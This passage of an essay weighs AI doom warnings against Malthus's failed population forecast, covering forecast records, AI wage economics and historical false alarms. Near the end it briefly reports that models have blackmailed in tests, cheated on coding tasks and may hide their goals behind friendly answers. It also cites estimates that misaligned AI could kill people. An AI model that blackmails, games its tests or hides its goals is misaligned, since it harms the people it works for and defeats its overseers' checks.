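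The researchers differ in their mix of views, however. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. He also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. This may be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who already worry are more likely to study them.

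In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which opens with the hope of "a dramatically better future" and then warns that AI could outrun anyone's ability to control it. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. Signatories are not a random sample, but a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) found that over half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found the American public similarly divided. People were hopeful about science, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing AI but not stopping it.

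### Limits sceptics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more like Malthus, because they expect obstacles between an invention and its promised effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject utopian and dystopian forecasts because both treat AI as something like a separate species. A normal technology, in their sense, can still transform the world, as electricity and the internet did.

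Their forecast rests on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, such as a large language model; building a product, such as a code editor that uses the model; and diffusion, in which people adopt the product and change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines. Kapoor told the Carnegie Endowment's podcast that AI's impact, too, would unfold over decades.

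The two have since kept to this position and begun measuring one of the obstacles. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they clarify the thesis, compare it with the much faster scenario *AI 2027*, and announce a book for 2027. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and several co-authors propose measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose, for example, that two agents each get nine tasks in ten right, but one always fails at the same kind of task and the other fails at random. A firm can give the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but it has to check everything the second agent does and may save very little.

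The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, replies that AIs are "deeply abnormal". For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Electricity does not fail like this, so the example counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as normal. But it equally supports their forecast, because strange failures give firms a reason to adopt AI slowly.

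Other sceptics doubt AI's abilities. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Forecasts that AI's abilities would stay limited have done badly since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared the results with 18 months of predictions, including his own, which had been bolder than most.

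| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

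Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, made some of the least accurate forecasts. Researchers also expected slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd attributes his own errors partly to not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had extended the trend by adding when he should have multiplied, a distinction Malthus would have recognised.

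Epoch AI, a research group, checked a different set of forecasts and found less to criticise. Its respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They missed badly only on a test of hacking skill, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%. Forecasters were sometimes close, then, but when they misjudged AI's ability, they mostly expected too little. Anyone who predicts that progress will soon stall therefore needs better evidence than the sceptics of 2024 had, although this record does not prove that AI has no ceiling, for the reason Malthus gave in his example of the sheep.

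The sceptics have a better record on AI's effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. By the end of 2025, AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% most people had predicted but still a small share. AI's abilities can therefore far exceed forecasts while its effect on the wider economy remains modest, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's stages.

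Malthus made a similar distinction. He expected great discoveries and denied only that they would permanently lift most people out of want. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe a delay, as when a factory owner takes thirty years to rearrange the machines and then benefits. In Malthus's theory, labourers get no lasting benefit because population growth uses up the gain.

### Copyable workers

Some economists think population growth could consume the gains again if workers become software. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains that think and work like the originals. Anyone with the hardware could copy an em, whereas a person takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Hanson argued that competition among ems would push wages down almost to the cost of the hardware they run on. He himself called the scenario "Malthusian",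 in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quoted at Econlib. Caplan considers the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it works once minds can be copied.

Suppose an AI worker does a job exactly as well as a person and costs $40 an hour to run. No employer will pay a person more than $40 an hour for that job. If the cost halves every year, the most a person can charge after *t* years is 40 × (½)ᵗ dollars an hour, which is $10 after two years and $5 after three. If that person needs $8 an hour to live, the job stops supporting them during the third year.

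In Malthus's theory, such a fall in wages corrects itself, because late marriages and child deaths make labour scarce again. With AI this correction fails, because if people leave the job or starve, owners can run more copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs. The wage settles at the price of the chips and electricity needed to keep a copy running, which may be far below what a person pays for food and rent.

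Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the argument into a standard economic model. Output is *Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, including AI labour, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to one, and the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. With illustrative exponents of *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, the wage falls by 84% if AI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes. If factories also multiply by 100, the wage falls by only 37%, and a rise of about 58% in *A* would cancel that fall. As in Malthus's argument, land holds wages down because nobody can make more of it, but in this example it does so slowly.

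So the outcome depends on whether technology can keep outpacing scarcity, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it might for many years, since AI would speed up invention as well as add workers, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This repeats the argument about the sheep's heads and has the same weakness, because it proves that a limit exists without showing where it is. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though these odds are his guesses and don't come from the model.

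Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work for which they give up less other output than a machine would. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 20 designs or 100 reports, and a person can produce a tenth of a design or one report. The machine gives up a fifth of a design for each report and the person only a tenth, so the person and the machine's owner both gain if the person writes reports and the machine designs. But if a design sells for a dollar, the owner will pay at most 20 cents for a report, so the person earns at most 20 cents an hour. Barnett is right that the principle guarantees a gain from trade but not a living wage.

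But the same principle exposes an assumption in the $40 example. An employer pays for a copy based on what its chips could earn elsewhere as well as its electricity bill. If the chips could earn $100 an hour designing drugs, nobody will use them for a job worth $40, and a person can keep that job. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in *We Won't be Missed*, where wages in the long run approach the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. Wages then hold up while computing is scarce and fall if it becomes cheap.

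A different reply is that workers could earn more from the tasks that machines cannot yet do. If AI does nine-tenths of a job for almost nothing, the remaining tenth limits how much anyone can produce, and the people who do it can charge more. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* therefore argues that workers should hope for large gains in the fields where AI does well. The effect could be strong, but it lasts only while people still do the remaining tenth. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers first raise wages by helping workers, but wages may later fall as fast as computer prices once computers take most of the jobs. Barnett adds that laws, distrust of machines and a preference for human service could protect some work for longer.

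The most important reply is that people do not have to live on wages. In a 2017 paper on AI and income distribution, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discussed how to save humanity from the "Malthusian destiny" that superhuman machines might bring, and argued that taxes could compensate the losers under plausible conditions. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, go further and expect wages to collapse while most people become far richer through investments, rent and state benefits. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where citizens make up 6% of the workforce, migrants do most of the work, and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. They calculate that a tenfold rise in output could fund payments of over $150,000 a year to every American from the age of 18.

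Malthus's objections to poor relief are much weaker in this future. The supply of most things grows enormously, so extra money need not just raise prices, and the population that grows is the machines, which do not receive the benefits. Food is a possible exception, because owners might want farmland for data centres. Hanson and Caplan agreed on much the same future for people. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan wrote that humans would consume well above subsistence, while a far larger number of intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist. If those machines are ems, with the feelings of the people they copy, the misery Malthus described would remain, because most of the population would still live at subsistence.

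The optimism of *Life after work* should also be discounted somewhat, because the people who wrote it run Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible. As evidence that the rich will share, it cites how much rich countries already tax and redistribute. But those governments have always depended on their citizens' work, and nobody knows how they would treat citizens whose work they did not need. *Life after work* admits that people who own nothing may be at risk, and it offers reassurance mainly to citizens of rich democracies. Its comparison with Qatar also assumes that trillions of machine workers will go on serving a tiny human elite, which Yudkowsky doubts.

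## What Malthus's failed forecast shows about AI warnings

Critics of AI pessimism often cite Malthus, who wrongly expected population growth to keep most people poor. The population is now far larger, and people are far richer. The critics conclude that AI pessimists are probably wrong too. The strength of their argument depends on why Malthus's forecast failed and how much AI warnings have in common with it.

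### Population and food since 1800

The UN (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and IISD, a sustainable-development institute, gives the UN's figure for births per woman as 2.3. Estimates for 1800 are rougher. The table's life expectancy figure comes from the historian James Riley, and its food figure comes from the economist Robert Fogel, whose food estimate covers only Britain, one of the better-fed countries of the time.

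| | About 1800 | Recent years |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 1 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Life expectancy at birth | 29 years | 73 years |
| Births per woman | 5 to 6 | 2.3 |
| Food per person per day | 2,200 calories (Britain) | 3,000 calories (world) |

Malthus's ratios would multiply an unchecked population by 512 and food by ten over the 225 years from 1800 to 2025. Food grew about elevenfold, assuming that the whole world ate as well as Britain did in 1800, and by more if it ate less well. That is slightly more than the tenfold growth Malthus's ratio gives, a rate he had thought far too generous. Population grew only eightfold.

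Malthus expected comfortable people to marry earlier and raise more children, but over time the opposite happened. As countries grew richer, fewer children died, and after a period of rapid population growth parents began to have smaller families. Demographers call this the demographic transition. A defender of Malthus could say that checks still held population down, as his theory requires. But most of those parents used contraception, which was close to the check Condorcet had hinted at and Malthus had condemned.

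Wealth does not fully explain the fall in fertility, however. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that the fall has been greatest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They estimate that world fertility has probably dropped below replacement, the rate that keeps a population steady, for the first time. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN predicts. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

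Historians disagree about how well Malthus described the world before 1800. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person of the Stone Age. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011) found that in 1500, societies with better technology had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes, which is what Malthus would have predicted.

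The historian Bret Devereaux is more critical. In ACOUP's *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), he grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises given enough time, but thinks societies rarely had that long. Farming populations grew slowly, so a new crop, a plague or an invasion usually arrived before a society had used up its gains. The Black Death did raise wages by killing workers, as the theory predicts, but Devereaux doubts that a somewhat smaller population would have made the plague much less deadly. He also points out that two societies can eat equally well but have very different living standards. A Roman with a tiled roof, good pottery and water from an aqueduct was better off than someone in a mud hut, even if both ate 3,000 calories a day.

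Part of this dispute is about what to measure, since food and wages can stay flat while pottery and tools become more common. Devereaux is less persuasive when he says Malthus generalised from Britain's unusual growth. Malthus took his rate of population growth from the United States, though that was an even more unusual case.

### How the optimists' forecasts turned out

Condorcet's predictions were mostly right. Average lifespan has risen by more than forty years since he predicted it would keep rising. He expected the end of slavery and equal rights for women, and every country has since abolished slavery in law, and women can vote almost everywhere that men can. He also expected nations to become more equal, but the income gap between the richest and poorest countries is much wider than it was in 1795. His claim that lifespan has "no assignable limit" remains unsettled, though nobody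 has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

Godwin did badly on the predictions that made him famous. People still sleep, age and die. Governments have grown instead of withering, and in rich countries they now spend over two-fifths of national income, compared with about a tenth in 1870. But he was right that ploughing could be done without a driver, as some tractors now do it, and that the earth could feed far more people than it did in 1793.

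Condorcet's best forecasts extended trends already under way, such as better medicine and wider schooling, while Godwin's worst depended on people acquiring powers that nobody had ever shown. This supports Malthus's rule that a forecaster should start from existing trends. But when Malthus applied the rule to lifespan, he saw no trend and failed to predict the large increase that followed.

### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

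The biologist Paul Ehrlich revived Malthus's argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968). He wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. There were famines, but not on that scale. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than population grew. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with a computer model, in which industrial society ran short of resources and suffered from severe pollution.

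The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find substitutes for anything scarce, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

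World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet the inflation-adjusted price of all five metals fell. Together the metals had lost almost 58% of their value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was somewhat lucky in his dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight?*, measured prices by how long someone had to work to buy the metals, and found that Simon would have won about 70% of the time. The two findings are compatible because wages rose faster than metal prices. Ehrlich might well have won the original bet in a different decade, but a win on metal prices would not have made his forecast of mass famine correct.

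### The comparison with AI

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) presents Yudkowsky as a new Ehrlich. It places Ehrlich's warning that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" beside Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten. It focuses mainly on what governments do when they believe such warnings. India forcibly sterilised people and China imposed its one-child policy, with support from institutions such as the World Bank. Yudkowsky has called for governments to track the chips used for AI and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

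The population policies did terrible harm, and much of that harm did little to lower birth rates. In China, the average number of children per woman had already fallen from about six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, before the one-child policy began. This is a strong reason to demand good evidence before using coercion, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. Governments could have responded to Ehrlich with schools and voluntary contraception instead.

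The essay also dismissed the idea that superintelligence was close, but sceptics have a poor record of their own on this point. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker, a psychologist, doubted that AI would make further large improvements. The 2022 debate was about whether later models would be able to do sums like adding one trophy to two. Anyone who judges AI pessimists by Ehrlich's record should also consider this record when judging AI sceptics.

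Several writers repeated the comparison in 2026 with longer lists of failed predictions. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, dates the first popular fear that technology would end civilisation to the years after the First World War. Britain's Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the share that Landau-Taylor says died in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Fears of radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted mines and nuclear winter followed. He thinks the public loses interest in each predicted apocalypse when it hasn't happened after twenty or thirty years.

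Landau-Taylor says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He accepts that technology grows more destructive over time, and he does not conclude that AI is safe. He complains that forecasters show only that a disaster is possible, then say that it is near.

The computer scientist Ben Recht also compares AI warnings to those of Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*. But in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) he calls AI forecasts "design documents", because they describe what wealthy companies are trying to build. This weakens the comparison, since nobody was spending trillions of dollars to bring about a famine.

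Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI wizards and prophets* borrows a gentler comparison from the journalist Charles Mann, whose book contrasts "wizards", who trust technology to overcome scarcity, with "prophets", who want people to live within limits. The post suggests that somebody could write a similar book about AI. It praises Mann for not declaring a winner, and does not argue that failed prophecies about food count against prophecies about AI.

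### Twenty failed warnings

The argument from failed warnings treats them as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely the next one is to be right. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). By this rule, after 20 warnings and no catastrophe, the next warning has a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 4.5%.

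A 1 in 22 chance of extinction is low enough to make Yudkowsky's near-certainty look strange, but too high to ignore. With 8.2 billion people alive, it amounts to about 370 million expected deaths, so even someone who accepts the whole argument has reason to spend a good deal on prevention.

The 4.5% also depends on the starting estimate. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 2, which is very high for the end of the world. If you instead start at 1 in 100, as the rule would give after 98 harmless warnings, another 20 failed warnings lower the estimate only to 1 in 120. The record of failures therefore changes the estimate of someone who believed most prophets far more than that of someone who already doubted them.

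The rule also assumes that the cases are alike. Ehrlich's warning was about food, where farmers could respond to rising prices and scientists had decades of experience in raising yields. The failure of his forecast tells us little about whether engineers can control a machine more intelligent than they are. Nuclear war is also an awkward entry, because the weapons still exist and so the warning has not failed in the way Ehrlich's did.

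Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. If each of 20 independent dangers had a 10% chance of killing everyone, only about 12% of worlds would survive them all (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), but people in every surviving world would look back on 20 false alarms. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors may treat their survival as evidence that the risk was low. This problem does not apply to Ehrlich's forecast, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of witnesses.

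Near misses are useful evidence here because survivors can count them. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* suggests that humanity came closest to annihilation in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Chance also matters in smaller events. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020) recalls that fog made Hitler end a speech early in November 1939, and thirteen minutes later a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. A good record may be partly luck, and we can't tell how much just by counting failures.

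### Warnings that people heeded and warnings that came true

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor lists smog, filthy rivers and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer among the problems that industry solved. But most wealthy countries ordered factories to clean up during the 1970s, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the ozone-damaging chemicals. James Lewis, whose *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* (CSIS) calls AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics, also says that dismantling nuclear arsenals reduced a real existential risk. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), approvingly quotes a newspaper's claim that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", which supporters of restraint on AI could also quote.

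This reply can excuse any failed forecast, so it needs evidence in each case. The evidence is good for the ozone layer, because scientists had measured the damage and knew which chemicals caused it. It is weak for Ehrlich, because India was already importing the new wheat in 1966, two years before his book appeared.

Other warnings came true, and on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the Second World War and AIDS as examples. He also lists dangers that people feared too little, including tobacco and lead in petrol. He argues that anyone who uses past panics as evidence would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so.

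Even deciding which warnings failed is hard. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 sums up the popular argument with examples such as the fear that machines would put textile workers out of work. Machines did put many of them out of work. Lewis counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill "tens of millions" as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But the World Health Organization, counting deaths above the normal number, estimated almost 15 million in just the first two years, which makes the warning much closer to right than wrong. If 3 of the 20 warnings had come true, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 4 in 22 chance, or 18%.

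### Whether anyone can test the warnings

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a different charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory they call "functionally unfalsifiable" because it predicts what a superintelligence will do but nothing definite about earlier systems. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training teaches a model to sound friendly whatever its goals. Barnett and his colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings in cookies, who might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, and that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

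This objection is hard to combine with the argument from Ehrlich. A warning that nobody can test cannot already have failed a test, so a critic can make only one of the two complaints about any particular claim.

The charge is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models, including cases of blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and his colleagues say that these are human vices, not signs of alien goals. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a powerful machine with human vices could still be dangerous. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum added that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. If so, both sides should expect to find no evidence of it now, and its absence doesn't much support either side. Barnett and his colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems gradually as AI grows stronger,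 but that is also untested on a superintelligence.

Other pessimists do give dates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will kill people, enslave them or otherwise end normal life within a year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees an over 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Mueller jokes that if everyone survives the decade, forecasters who said 10% will claim to have been "90 percent right".

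The joke is about a real weakness. If you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that Shlegeris's 20% is correct and a 50% chance that the true risk is zero, a year without disaster should lower your confidence in his figure only to 44%. He also said there would probably be no disaster. Ten such forecasts about separate dangers would be a better test, because if all ten were correct, the chance of no disaster would be only about 11%.

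Critics also have to judge a forecast by what it predicted. After discussing extinction in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker remarks that 2027 was the most likely year according to the forecast *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* gave that as the most likely year for the arrival of AGI, and in its story the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

Malthus's forecast was easier to test than AI warnings are, because birth records could prove it wrong long before the earth was full. AI pessimists could make their warnings easier to test by predicting what the next few generations of models will do and saying which results would change their minds.
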